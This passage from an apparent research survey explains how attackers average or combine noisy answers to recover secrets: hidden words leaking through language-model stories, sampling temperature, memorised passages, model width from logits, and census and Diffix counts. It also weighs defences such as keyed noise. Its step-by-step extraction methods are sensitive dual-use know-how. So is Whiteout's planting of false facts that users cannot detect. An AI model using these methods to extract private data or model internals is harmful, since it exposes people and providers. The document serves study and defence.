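Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme and image connected with the word. For six of the seven, the reader picked the wrong story more often than the right one. With Claude Opus 4.6, the reader was right only 25% of the time. An attacker who knows about the instruction can therefore pick the other story and be right 75% of the time. The instruction did make it much harder to name the word outright, with successes across all seven models falling from 45 in 210 to 2.

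Several answers together can reveal what a single one hides. Under the stricter instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about lighthouse keepers in 10 or 11 of 15 stories, for secrets as unrelated as "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Nobody could learn the secret from the hospital story alone, but someone who had read the other stories would notice that the lighthouse keeper was missing.

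The experiments didn't include an attacker who reads many stories written with the same secret. If the reader's choices were independent, taking the majority over five pairs of stories would raise accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 from 78% to about 93%. But the reader gets some words wrong every time. GPT-5.4 always recognised its own stories for "entropy" and never those for "bracket". More stories would only make it more confident in the wrong answer for "bracket", unless the attacker had learned beforehand which words' answers to reverse.

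Short jokes leaked nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Similarly, Qwen3-8B produced nearly the same list for every PIN when it could choose only from the numbers 1 to 10. Holtzman and West suspect that models leak in stories partly because they add so little randomness. When two plots are about equally attractive to the model, the secret determines which one it writes. More randomness might therefore make the secret harder to detect in each story, but they didn't vary the temperature, and the output that leaked least in their tests was also the least varied.

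### Working out the temperature

Sometimes the sampling settings themselves are the secret. Companies that build writing tools on someone else's model may pay people to judge which temperature gives the best text, and a competitor could save that expense by copying the result. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, showed how. They sent the prompt "Students opened their" thousands of times and counted the next tokens. If the model gives two tokens probabilities p₁ and p₂ at temperature 1, and they make up shares q₁ and q₂ of the samples, then

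T = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(q₁/q₂)

The attacker has to know p₁ and p₂, which some interfaces reveal and anyone can compute if the tool uses an open model. The temperature estimate was poor with 1,000 samples, but with 10,000 it averaged 0.857 for a true temperature of 0.85. Identifying every setting took at most about 400,000 very short queries, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40 on the four versions of GPT-3 then on sale.

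One proposed defence is to replace one generated token in ten with a random one. With these replacements, the temperature estimates were too high, at 1.07 for a true temperature of 0.9 and 0.79 for 0.7. Perplexity rose by at most about 9%, perhaps because the replacement can come from the most likely tokens.

More samples alone don't correct this error, because the replacements shift the average. But an attacker who knows the replacement rule can correct for the shift. If the replacements are drawn evenly from the k most likely tokens, a token with a true share of q appears with a share of 0.9q + 0.1/k. Subtracting 0.1/k and dividing by 0.9 recovers q. Naseh and colleagues tested only an attacker who used the original formula and ignored the replacements.

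### Memorised passages

To extract a memorised passage, an attacker needs the model to write it out only once. This happens within n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single sample. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) builds a definition on this. A passage counts as extractable if, given its opening, the model completes it word for word at least once in n samples with a probability of at least q. The number of samples this takes follows directly, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out:

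n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

The same formula holds for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

Researchers usually supply 50 tokens and check whether the model produces the next 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens, so small differences in the model's confidence about each token change it greatly. The table assumes that the model is equally confident about every token.

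| Probability of each right token | Probability of all 50 | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 38 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 580 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 210,000 |

Ordinary sampling can reveal memorized passages that greedy output misses. If a wrong token is slightly more likely than the correct one at just one of the 50 steps, greedy output never produces the passage, but repeated sampling eventually does. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* warns that developers who test with greedy output, as the makers of Gemini and Llama did in their 2024 reports, may underestimate how much memorized text users see.

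Raising the temperature protects a long passage much better than a single fact. In a 50-token passage where each correct token has a probability of 95% and one rival has the other 5%, temperature 2 lowers the 95% to 81%. An attacker who waits for the whole passage then needs about 92,000 samples instead of 38, because the loss multiplies over the 50 tokens. Doubling the temperature only about quadruples the samples an attacker needs to detect a small shift in one token's probability.

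The attacker can instead recover the passage one token at a time, because the right token is still the most common one at every step. The attacker requests a single token 19 times, adds the majority answer to the opening, and moves on to the next token. About 950 of these short queries give the same 95% chance of success. This works only if the service lets users continue a text of their choice, and it fails on passages where a wrong token is the most common one at some step. For ordinary users, the noise raises the share of wrong tokens from 5% to 19%.

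Collecting more samples also produces more false positives. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model can reproduce a passage it never saw in training because the text is predictable. The paper therefore measures how probable comparable passages from outside the training data are, and counts a training passage as memorised only if its probability is clearly higher. Similarly, when an attacker is looking for someone's phone number, the model may have invented a number that appears once in a thousand answers, so the attacker has to check whether it appears more often than other numbers.

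The amount of text at risk is uncertain. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and notes that these are averages for particular models, datasets and extraction methods.

### Overwriting a private fact

Repeated queries can't recover a fact that is no longer in the distribution the model samples from. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) try to remove birthdays, email addresses and home addresses from that distribution. To apply Whiteout, the model's owner invents a false value for the person who asked for protection, has the model write about ten sentences that state it, and trains the model a little further on those sentences. Whiteout doesn't teach the model to refuse, so attackers have no refusal to get around.

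Ha and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Before the treatment, the models usually gave the true value of each fact. Afterwards, the researchers asked about each fact 100 times, using ten wordings and ten random seeds, and never got the true value. They also repeatedly told the models, within one conversation, that the last answer was wrong and asked for another. After about ten attempts, the models mostly repeated themselves, and the true value had not come up. Scores on three reasoning tests changed little, even when the researchers protected 500 facts in one model.

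Failing to find the true value in 100 answers doesn't prove that it is gone. A value with a 3% chance of appearing in each answer would be absent from 100 independent answers about 5% of the time. Ha and colleagues' sampling settings made such a value even less likely to appear. They used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so a value with a small remaining probability might never come up.

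The token probabilities for one person are better evidence. The true birthday was 8 August 1981 and the false one was 23 July 1970. The treatment cut the model's probability for August from 99% to 0.14%. Even when given the right month, the model gave the right day a probability of about zero. Averaging many answers from this model would give a good estimate of its output distribution, but the true date doesn't stand out as likely in that distribution. In a separate test on three models, a membership inference method scored the true birthdays about the same as 500 random dates.

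August may still stand out by being rare. The five most likely months shared about 94% of the probability, which leaves roughly 1% for each of the other months except August. An attacker who suspected that the model had learned to avoid the true month might look for an unusually rare one. A single case can't show whether this is a pattern, and Ha and colleagues didn't test for it.

Whiteout costs about $0.14 per fact on GPT-4o-mini and leaves the model's other answers almost unchanged, whereas noise affects everyone's answers. But Whiteout protects only the facts someone has asked the owner to protect, and it makes the model state something false. More than 80% of the answers about protected facts gave exactly the invented value, and a user couldn't tell from their form that they were wrong.

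## Experiments with noise that stays the same for the same query

The main defence against averaging is fixed noise, which depends only on the query and a secret key. Sending the same query a thousand times then reveals no more than sending it once, but an attacker can still send many different queries about the same fact.

### Altered scores that never vary

MemGuard, an early example by Jia and colleagues, uses a hash of the query to decide whether to alter the scores. The provider calculates the alteration instead of choosing it at random. It trains its own classifier to guess from a set of scores whether a record was in the training data, then looks for the smallest change to the scores that brings this classifier's estimate to 50% without changing the top label. A change that works against this classifier usually also works against the different ones attackers use.

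On a dataset of places people visited, the best attack classified 81.1% of records correctly without the defence. When MemGuard could change the scores by a total of about 0.8 on average across all classes, no attack did better than guessing. A change of that size could lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.55, which matters to customers who use the scores. Two of the attacks were adapted to the defence, one by training on altered scores and the other by rounding scores to one decimal place.

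All of these attacks used one set of scores for each record. MemGuard never changes a label, so it would not affect Rahimian and colleagues' label-only attack, which also worked well on location data.

### Reading a model's width from its logits

An attacker who wants a fact about the model itself can combine answers to thousands of different prompts, so fixed noise has to protect against more than repeated queries. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to find the width of commercial language models, which is how many numbers the last hidden layer passes to the step that computes the logits.

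That step multiplies the hidden numbers by a fixed table of weights. In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, each answer is a list of five logits computed from two hidden numbers. A third answer is therefore a weighted sum of two earlier ones, unless those two are multiples of each other. The rank of a collection of answers is the largest number of them that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. With enough answers, the rank equals the width.

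The attacker sends more random prompts than the model's width, stacks the logits in a table and computes the table's singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, about 2,048 singular values are large and the rest are nearly zero, which matches its width of 2,048. Carlini and colleagues estimated the width to within one on five of six open models. OpenAI confirmed their results for five of its own models, where the queries cost between $1 and $800.

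Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of Llama-7B with 8 bits and then 4 bits each instead of 16, and still recovered the same width from the same number of queries. They also added noise to the logits, keeping it the same whenever a prompt was repeated. They expected more noise to make extraction harder and the model less useful, but they measured only the error in the extracted weights.

Another suggested defence is a decoy. The provider adds extra weights to the last step and feeds them random numbers, which makes GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. The random numbers must stay the same for the same query. If they changed each time, an attacker could send one prompt twice and subtract one answer from the other, which would cancel the real logits and leave only the decoy. Repeating this with a few hundred prompts would show that the decoy has a rank of 256, and the attacker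 could subtract that from 1,024 to get the true width of 768.

### Noise computed from the hidden state

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, looked for noise that would hide Mistral-7B's width of 4,096. The simplest fixed noise is a single list of offsets that the provider adds to the logits of every prompt. It fails because it adds at most one new direction to the table, and the attacker can remove that direction by subtracting one answer from all the others.

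Fresh noise adds variation in every direction, which hides the drop in the singular values, but the attacker can average the noise away. In one test, Boyle and colleagues used noise that added 2 to a random half of the logits. The drop began to reappear once they averaged about 40 noisy answers to each of 10,000 prompts.

They therefore generate the noise with a pseudorandom function, which turns an input and a secret key into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. The input is the model's last hidden state, the 4,096 numbers from which it computes the logits. Repeating a prompt produces the same hidden state and therefore the same noise, while a different prompt gets noise that looks unrelated. They rejected a simpler design that computes the noise from the last few tokens of the prompt, because an attacker could give every answer the same noise by ending every prompt with the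 same tokens.

The keyed noise still hid the width when Boyle and colleagues averaged 50 tables of answers, the most they tried. But each of the 50 tables came from different prompts, whereas the test of fresh noise averaged answers to the same prompts. Averaging over different prompts shrinks the differences between the true logits as fast as it shrinks the noise, so it shouldn't help the attacker at any number of tables. They suspect this loss of signal explains the result, and leave open whether the defence fails with more tables.

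A better attack would use more prompts and not average them. The model's own logits vary in only 4,096 directions, while the noise varies equally in all 32,000 directions, one for each token in the vocabulary. With enough prompts, an attacker can count the directions that vary more than the noise alone would. According to a standard result on random matrices, a direction stands out once its variance exceeds about

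σ² × √(V/N)

where σ² is the variance of the noise on each logit, V is the vocabulary size and N is the number of different prompts. Repeating every prompt k times against fresh noise divides σ² by k. Against keyed noise, the attacker can only increase N, and needs k² times as many prompts for the same effect. Fresh noise began to fail at 40 repeats of 10,000 prompts, or 400,000 answers. By this estimate, keyed noise of the same size would begin to fail at around 16 million answers.

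Keyed noise would therefore make this attack about 40 times as expensive, but would not prevent it. The extra cost could still matter, because each of these answers is a full list of 32,000 logits, and the most efficient attack by Carlini and colleagues on a commercial interface recovered only about four logits per query.

Keyed noise also has a practical weakness that the experiments don't address. A pseudorandom function gives unrelated outputs for inputs that differ only in the last digit, so the slight run-to-run variation of a hosted model would produce new noise. An attacker who repeats a prompt may therefore get fresh noise unless the provider makes its calculations exactly reproducible. Boyle and colleagues mention that a provider could hash the full text of the prompt instead, which would avoid this problem.

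### What the keyed noise costs

Simply adding keyed noise to the logits often changes which token ranks first. To reduce this, Boyle and colleagues first apply the softplus function:

softplus(αz) = ln(1 + e^(αz))

Here z is a logit and α is a scale factor drawn at random between 1 and 4 for each prompt. Softplus leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones up to just above zero. Because α stretches the gaps between the top logits, noise is less likely to reorder them.

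Softplus alone is no defence, because the attacker can invert the formula. Adding a constant to some of the logits afterwards didn't help enough. When the constant was +1, the attacker could shift each answer to a common average, invert the formula and estimate a width of about 3,600. When it was −1, the attacker could identify the constant from the most negative values and remove it. Only softplus with Gaussian noise withstood every attack tested.

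They measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and with the perplexity that a larger model assigned to Mistral-7B's text. The table also gives the share of probability that the defence moved between tokens. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Change to the logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Probability moved | Width hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 3.40 | 0% | No |
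| Gaussian noise on 25% of logits | 55.28% | 3.58 | 14% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on 50% | 53.65% | 3.74 | 23% | Yes |
| 2 added to 50% | 49.28% | 4.49 | 34% | Yes |
| 3 added to 10% | 44.75% | 6.43 | 47% | Yes |
| Softplus only | 57.78% | 3.26 | 48% | No |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on 25% | 56.55% | 3.37 | 50% | Yes |

Additive noise lowered MMLU scores by between 2.5 and 13 points, while softplus with Gaussian noise lowered them by just over one. But softplus with Gaussian noise also moved half of the probability, more than any other version, and neither quality test would detect much of that shift. MMLU scores depend on which answer ranks first, and Mistral-7B generated the text for the perplexity test at a temperature of 0.1, which almost eliminates unlikely tokens.

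At temperature 1, users could see a large difference. Suppose the best token has a logit of 12 and 30,000 others have a logit of −5. Normally the others share about 0.1% of the probability. Softplus with α = 1 raises their logits to almost zero. They then share about 16%, so roughly one token in six would be nonsense. Setting α = 2 nearly removes this problem but doubles the gaps between the top tokens, as if the provider had halved the temperature.

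The loss in answer quality also depends on the model. Adding Gaussian noise to a quarter of the logits raised Mistral-7B's perplexity by 5%, but GPT-2's by 64%, from 19.34 to 31.63.

It is also uncertain how long the softplus version would resist attacks. Three-quarters of the values in each answer carry no Gaussian noise, and softplus never produces a negative number, so an attacker knows that any negative value carries noise. Boyle and colleagues didn't find a way to exploit the Gaussian version, and they call for more research on attacks.

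### Disguising the same numbers again and again

*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of fresh and fixed randomness, in a setting where the user has the secret and the provider is the attacker. A small firm, such as a bakery, asks a cloud language model for pricing advice. Its software disguises the firm's prices and costs before sending the prompt, then converts the answer back. The provider knows the method and the typical prices and margins in the firm's industry, and can link all the prompts from one account.

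One disguise multiplies every amount in a prompt by the same secret number. A jacket priced at 104.03 with a unit cost of 90.01 becomes one priced at 195.47 with a unit cost of 169.13. This hides the amounts but not the profit margin, which is 13.5% in both cases. Another disguise multiplies each amount by a different number. A third, the order-preserving map, uses a secret curve over a public scale to replace the amounts while keeping their order. Li and colleagues also tested Preempt, published software that adds fresh noise to each amount.

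Real firms don't publish their costs, so the experiments used invented firms with realistic margins. Sixty of these firms each sent 16 prompts about the same product, with a new secret for every prompt. A guess at the margin counted as correct if it was within 5 percentage points, and a guess at the unit cost if it was within 10%. An attacker who ignored the prompts and used only industry figures got 20% of margins and 15% of costs right.

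| Disguise | What the attacker guessed | Correct after 1 prompt | Correct after 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same multiplier for all amounts | Unit cost | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Different multiplier for each amount | Unit cost | 18.9% | 57.2% |
| Order-preserving map | Margin | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Preempt at ε = 2 | Margin | 18.9% | 51.1% |

For the multipliers, Li and colleagues work out how fast the secrecy wears off. Each multiplier lies between 0.1 and 10, so one disguised price leaves a range of possible true prices whose ends differ by a factor of 100. Every further prompt rules out part of this range. On a logarithmic scale, its expected width after n prompts is

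2 ln(100) / (n + 1)

which falls from 4.61 for one prompt to 0.54 for 16. By then the highest possible price is typically only about 1.7 times the lowest. The uncertainty falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of ordinary averaging, because the multipliers have hard limits. A very high or very low one rules out many prices at once.

They also compared fresh maps with a single map that the firm reuses for every prompt. An attacker who looks only at the target product sees the same disguised numbers each time, so testing only this attacker would make reuse look safe. They therefore used a stronger attacker who also considers the other products in each prompt. Over 16 prompts, this attacker's success rose from 23.9% to 53.9% with fresh maps, but only to 24.4% with one reused map. Before rounding, the two gains differ by 29.4 points (95% confidence interval 18.3 to 40.6). A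 still more exact attacker gained 5.6 points against the reused map, and the confidence interval for that gain extends to about 14.

A theorem in the same work explains why reusing the secret helps. If the firm always uses the same secret, each number it shows has one disguised value before rounding. A provider with a list of all these values could reproduce the numbers in any prompt by selecting some and rounding them, so all the prompts together can't reveal more than the list does. The theorem requires that the disguise of one number doesn't depend on which others appear with it, that the firm decides in advance which numbers to show, and that the true values don't change.

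The theorem does not guarantee that the single view is safe. If all amounts have the same multiplier, one view reveals every margin. Fresh secrets are sometimes harmless. If a disguise depends only on the order of the numbers, any number of fresh versions reveals only that order. The map that Li and colleagues tested leaks more because it also depends on where each number lies on the public scale.

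### The stored answers in Chrome

Reusing one noisy answer is an older idea from telemetry, the automatic collection of statistics from people's software. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google used on a limited scale in its Chrome browser. It builds on randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s. In one version, a person flips coins to decide whether to answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully or at random. They give the true answer 75% of the time, so a single "yes" proves little.

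Repeating the same question with new coin flips soon reveals the true answer, because each "yes" triples the odds that it is "yes" and each "no" divides them by three. After 75 "yes" and 25 "no" answers, the odds have grown by a factor of 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³.

With RAPPOR, the browser generates one noisy answer, stores it and uses it in place of the true answer from then on. Sending the same stored answer every time could let someone track the user, so the browser also adds fresh noise to each report. Someone who collects many reports can average away the fresh noise, but recovers only the stored answer, which may be false.

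This protection weakens when the true value changes in a predictable way. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of a browser that reports its user's age in days. The age changes every day, so each day's value gets a new stored answer, and after enough days these answers together reveal the age.

### Asking the same thing differently

If the noise depends on the query, an attacker can deliberately draw new noise by sending a slightly different query about the same fact, as happens by accident in RAPPOR when the age changes. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a published attack of this kind, the Smoothing Attack, which averages a classifier's answers over altered copies of an input.

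Altered copies of a query are slightly less useful to an attacker than exact repeats with fresh noise, because the true score also changes a little from copy to copy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the variances add, so the attacker needs 25% more answers. In the earlier example of telling a score of 0.90 from one of 0.88, that means about 680 answers instead of 540. This assumes the alterations don't erase the gap between the two cases.

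Prompts to a language model are easy to vary. Suppose a provider fixes the sampling noise, so that a request for ten random numbers always returns the same list. An attacker looking for a hidden PIN, as in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, can no longer collect 20 lists by repeating the request. But they can put a different serial number in front of each request, which gives 20 prompts and 20 independent lists. The serial number probably has little effect on how the PIN influences the list.

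MemGuard's rounding makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can find a value close to a rounding boundary and push it across. When records consist of yes-or-no entries, flipping any one entry changes the hash, and each record in the location data has 446 of them.

MemGuard alters the scores when a random number is below p, and because it uses no secret key, the attacker can compute that number for any query without sending it. The attacker could try small changes to a query offline until one gave a number such as 0.999, then send only that copy. Unless p was above that number, the answer would contain the copy's true scores. None of the attacks that Jia and colleagues tested does this. A secret key would prevent the offline search, but the attacker could still average over copies.

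If a provider gives all similar queries the same additive noise, an attacker can remove it completely by subtracting one answer from another. An attacker searching for a misleading input already subtracts the scores of two nearly identical images, so shared noise would leave the differences exact. The same kind of cancellation affected Diffix, a database system with fixed noise. Boyle and colleagues rejected noise computed from the last few tokens for a similar reason.

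### Denoising without repeats

Some attacks remove noise from answers to different queries by learning what clean answers look like. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal version of this attack for copying a classifier. The attacker generates many plausible sets of clean scores, applies the provider's defence to each, and stores the results in a lookup table. When the service returns a perturbed answer, the attacker looks up all the sets of clean scores that would have produced it and averages them. If only one set matches, the attacker recovers the clean answer exactly from a single query.

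This attack works on noise that stays the same, provided the attacker can reproduce it. Tang and colleagues leave random noise out of their analysis because an attacker with unlimited queries can average it away. Noise that depends on a secret key fits neither case, because repeating a query doesn't change it and the attacker can't reproduce it.

The attacker can still simulate noise with the same distribution and use it to make good guesses about the clean scores. Suppose a classifier's scores are nearly always 0.99 or 0.01. A noisy score of 0.85 then almost certainly comes from 0.99, and the attacker can correct it without another query. This helps an attacker train a surrogate on typical answers, but it helps much less with telling 0.90 from 0.88 for one record, because both are plausible clean scores.

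In practice, attackers approximate the lookup table with a neural network. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, presented attacks designed to get past defences that perturb a model's answers. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes a framework that first identifies the defence from the statistical pattern of the answers, then uses a generative model to restore the clean ones. It improved the accuracy of surrogates by up to 82.42% against four defences. That figure is the best case and isn't specific to keyed random noise, but the method doesn't depend on repeating queries.

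A provider can limit such attacks by returning the same perturbed answer for many different clean answers. Tang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the attacker's expected error. This limit is higher when the attacker remains more uncertain about the clean scores after seeing the perturbed ones. One version of their defence aims to maximise the limit while keeping the top label and restricting the total change to the scores. This protects by removing information from the answer, as when a database returns zero for every small count.

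### Errors that never go away

Fixed noise also prevents honest users from correcting an error by asking again. Suppose a provider flips 10% of a classifier's yes-or-no labels. With fresh noise, a customer who asks three times and takes the majority gets the wrong label 2.8% of the time. With fixed noise, one input in ten always returns the wrong label, no matter how often or by whom it is submitted.

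Fixed noise does little harm in telemetry, because Google wanted totals over many browsers and could correct for the expected share of false answers. But a doctor who submits one patient's scan needs that answer to be right. Fixed noise makes results reproducible, which Boyle and colleagues count as an advantage, but the repeated answer may be wrong.

Attackers can benefit from fixed noise too. An attacker who finds a malicious file that passes as harmless can send it again and know that it will pass every time, whereas with fresh noise the same file might be caught on a later attempt.

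## What happened to noise in deployed systems

The best-documented uses of noise in deployed systems are in databases that slightly alter the counts they report about groups of people. Outside researchers found ways to remove the noise from two of these databases, and both operators responded publicly. In a third case, language model providers add random padding to encrypted answers to hide their topics.

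### Diffix

Diffix, a commercial product from the startup Aircloak, sits between an analyst and a database. It accepts unlimited queries in a restricted version of SQL and adds noise to each count. Every condition in a query, such as "age = 37", contributes two random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. According to *Diffix-Birch* (2018), a description by the system's designers, the first number depends only on the condition, so an attacker can't average it away by repeating the query. The second also depends on exactly which people the query counts, which is meant to stop an attacker from comparing two groups that differ by one person. Diffix also withholds counts below about four.

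This design makes Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack harder, because the attack needs counts for random groups. Listing 50 people in a query takes 50 conditions, which together add noise with a standard deviation of 10. For a database of n = 100 people, that is about the √n level at which the attack stops working.

Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, got around this by using very few conditions to select a seemingly random group. Their queries multiplied each customer's ID by a prime number, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and counted the customer only if a certain decimal digit was, for example, below 5. With the prime 2 and the power 0.7, customer 2744 gives 414.562. A query that tests whether the third decimal is below 5 counts this customer, because that digit is 2. Changing the prime, the power or the digit selects a new group.

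The attackers wanted to know which of 827 real bank loans had a particular status. They knew the customers' IDs and sent 3,500 different queries about each of four ID ranges, each containing 73 to 142 loans. The noise added to the answers had a standard deviation of 4. The attackers then used linear programming to find the statuses that best fitted the answers, and identified the status correctly for all 455 loans in those ranges.

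They used far more queries than they needed. In simulations with 100 people and the same noise, about 1,150 queries were enough for 95% accuracy. With 2,550 queries, accuracy fell below 95% only when the standard deviation of the noise reached 7.

Aircloak had invited the attack through a bounty programme with prizes of up to $5,000, and confirmed that it had succeeded completely. It then banned mathematical functions on columns, such as customer IDs, where most values belong to one person. In a second bounty programme in 2020, Dick, Joseph and Schutzman attacked a database of taxi rides and got past the ban by using the latitude where each ride began (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020, *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*). Many rides had a latitude of zero, so Diffix didn't treat the column as identifying, but within a well-chosen set of about 450 rides every latitude was different. The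 attack recovered whether passengers had paid by card or in cash with over 95% accuracy. A version that worked digit by digit recovered about 90% of the social security numbers in a test column.

Aircloak responded by banning arithmetic inside rounding functions, which both attacks had used. Researchers then automated the search for attacks. *QuerySnout* (2022) describes a program that found attacks on Diffix at least as good as the ones experts had designed. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) describes a faster program that also found ways around defences Aircloak had added after earlier attacks.

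The latest version, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), no longer lets analysts choose which people a query includes. This blocks the known attacks that infer a person's attributes, but Stevanoski and colleagues say it drastically reduces the system's general usefulness. Aircloak first promised unlimited, flexible queries with little noise, but eventually gave up most of the flexibility.

### When the noise reveals the secret

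*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on Diffix that uses its noise as evidence. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in his postcode and wants to know whether he has HIV. The first query counts the people in the postcode who don't have HIV. The second adds the condition "age is not 37".

If Bob has HIV, neither query counts him, so both cover the same people. The noise for the conditions they share is then identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other, leaving only the noise for the extra condition. If Bob doesn't have HIV, the first query counts him and the second doesn't, so the noise that depends on the people counted differs between the two answers and doesn't cancel.

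The true counts differ by at most one, which would be hard to detect through the noise, but the size of the noise differs much more between the two cases. If the attacker knows and uses five facts about Bob, the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 1.4 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. Using more conditions adds more noise and makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

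To get several samples, the attacker adds conditions that exclude nobody, such as "age is not 15" in a query about adults. Diffix adds new noise for each condition. If Bob has HIV, this noise cancels too, and the difference between the two answers stays the same apart from rounding. Otherwise, the difference varies from one condition to the next. Ten such variations take 20 queries, plus one to check that the known facts match only Bob.

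The researchers tested this on four datasets with a yes-or-no secret for each person. The attack was right for 91% to 97% of the people it judged vulnerable, and it typically needed about 300 queries per person because it had to search for a suitable combination of facts. Another version, which never used more than 32 queries, could attack 55% of people and correctly inferred the secrets of 92% of them. The attack did equally well on a dataset in which the researchers had replaced the secrets with random values, so it wasn't guessing from people's other characteristics.

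Gadotti and colleagues ran these tests on their own reconstruction of Diffix, built from its published description, so the percentages may not carry over exactly to the product. Aircloak acknowledged an early version of the attack but said that the datasets it had analysed rarely met the attack's requirements. The researchers then developed the version with harmless extra conditions, which automatically checks whether a person is vulnerable.

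This failure is specific to one kind of fixed noise. Noise that depended only on the text of the query and a secret key would have revealed nothing about who was in the group. But an attacker could then have averaged out that noise with differently worded queries that count the same people, which the second kind of noise was supposed to prevent.

### TableBuilder

TableBuilder, an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, lets people count census respondents with chosen characteristics. It uses the noise algorithm that Asghar and Kaafar studied. Queries that count exactly the same people get the same noise, so their attack splits one group in many different ways to get different noise.

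Suppose an attacker wants the true total number of people in four suburbs. They can ask for the count in the first suburb and the count in the other three, then add the two answers. They can do the same with the first two suburbs and the last two, or with any other split into two groups. Four suburbs allow seven such splits, and 12 allow 2,047. Each group contains different people and so gets its own noise, but the true counts in every split add up to the same total.

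With noise between −2 and +2, each count has a variance of 2, and the sum of two counts has a variance of 4. Averaging 200 splits reduces the standard deviation of the sum from 2 to 0.14. Since the true total is a whole number, rounding the average gives the wrong answer about once in 2,500 attempts. To find the count for a single category, the attacker measures the total with and without that category and subtracts.

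On an artificial dataset with 107 categories, an attack using 400 queries per category, or about 43,000 in total, recovered every count exactly. It also distinguished the six small counts that the system had suppressed from the 56 categories that were empty. A second test tried to recover the number of people of each age in US census data on 32,561 people. The table shows the share of ages for which the answer was exactly right.

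| Range of the noise | 100 queries per age | 200 queries | 400 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to +2 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| −3 to +3 | 80.9% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| −5 to +5 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 88.4% | 93.4% |

The results fit the square law closely. Noise between −5 and +5 has five times the variance of noise between −2 and +2, and the attack needed five times as many queries to get 93% of the counts right.

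Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on an interface that imitated TableBuilder and used the same algorithm. For ethical reasons, they didn't attack the real census data. The bureau acknowledged to them that the attack applied to its tool, and said it planned to limit each user's queries, give unregistered guests only coarser data, and monitor usage.

In public, the Australian Bureau of Statistics took a different tone. Its *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019) called the claims "incorrect and alarmist". It argued that nobody could rebuild the whole census because TableBuilder doesn't contain all of it, and pointed to the bureau's registration process and checks on patterns of use. A month later, *ABS response to TableBuilder article* (2019) said the bureau had put measures in place to address what it called a "theoretical vulnerability", and that it hadn't disclosed all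 of its protections to the researchers.

The bureau was right that the test left out some of its protections. But apart from the noise, the protections it described mostly restrict who can use the tool and how much they can ask, or make the data coarser, and they don't stop averaging. A limit on queries would have to be very strict, because 100 queries per category were enough to recover most counts when the noise was small. An ordinary researcher building detailed tables could easily need more than that.

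### Hiding the topic of a conversation

An outsider can learn something about a language model's answers without sending any queries. Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not its length, so anyone who can watch the network, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, can see the size and timing of each packet.

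In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal what a conversation is about. They asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different wordings 100 times each, and also sent about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from those two signals alone, and tested them on wordings they hadn't seen. A classifier scores 100% if it finds every target conversation without a false alarm, and about 50% if it guesses. For most of the models, the best classifier scored above 97%.

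The models were already sampling at temperature 1, so answers to the same question could differ, but this didn't hide the topic. Varying GPT-4o's temperature between 0 and 1 made no statistically significant difference to the attack. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) later found that changing the temperature made encrypted traffic somewhat harder to identify, but larger changes didn't always help more.

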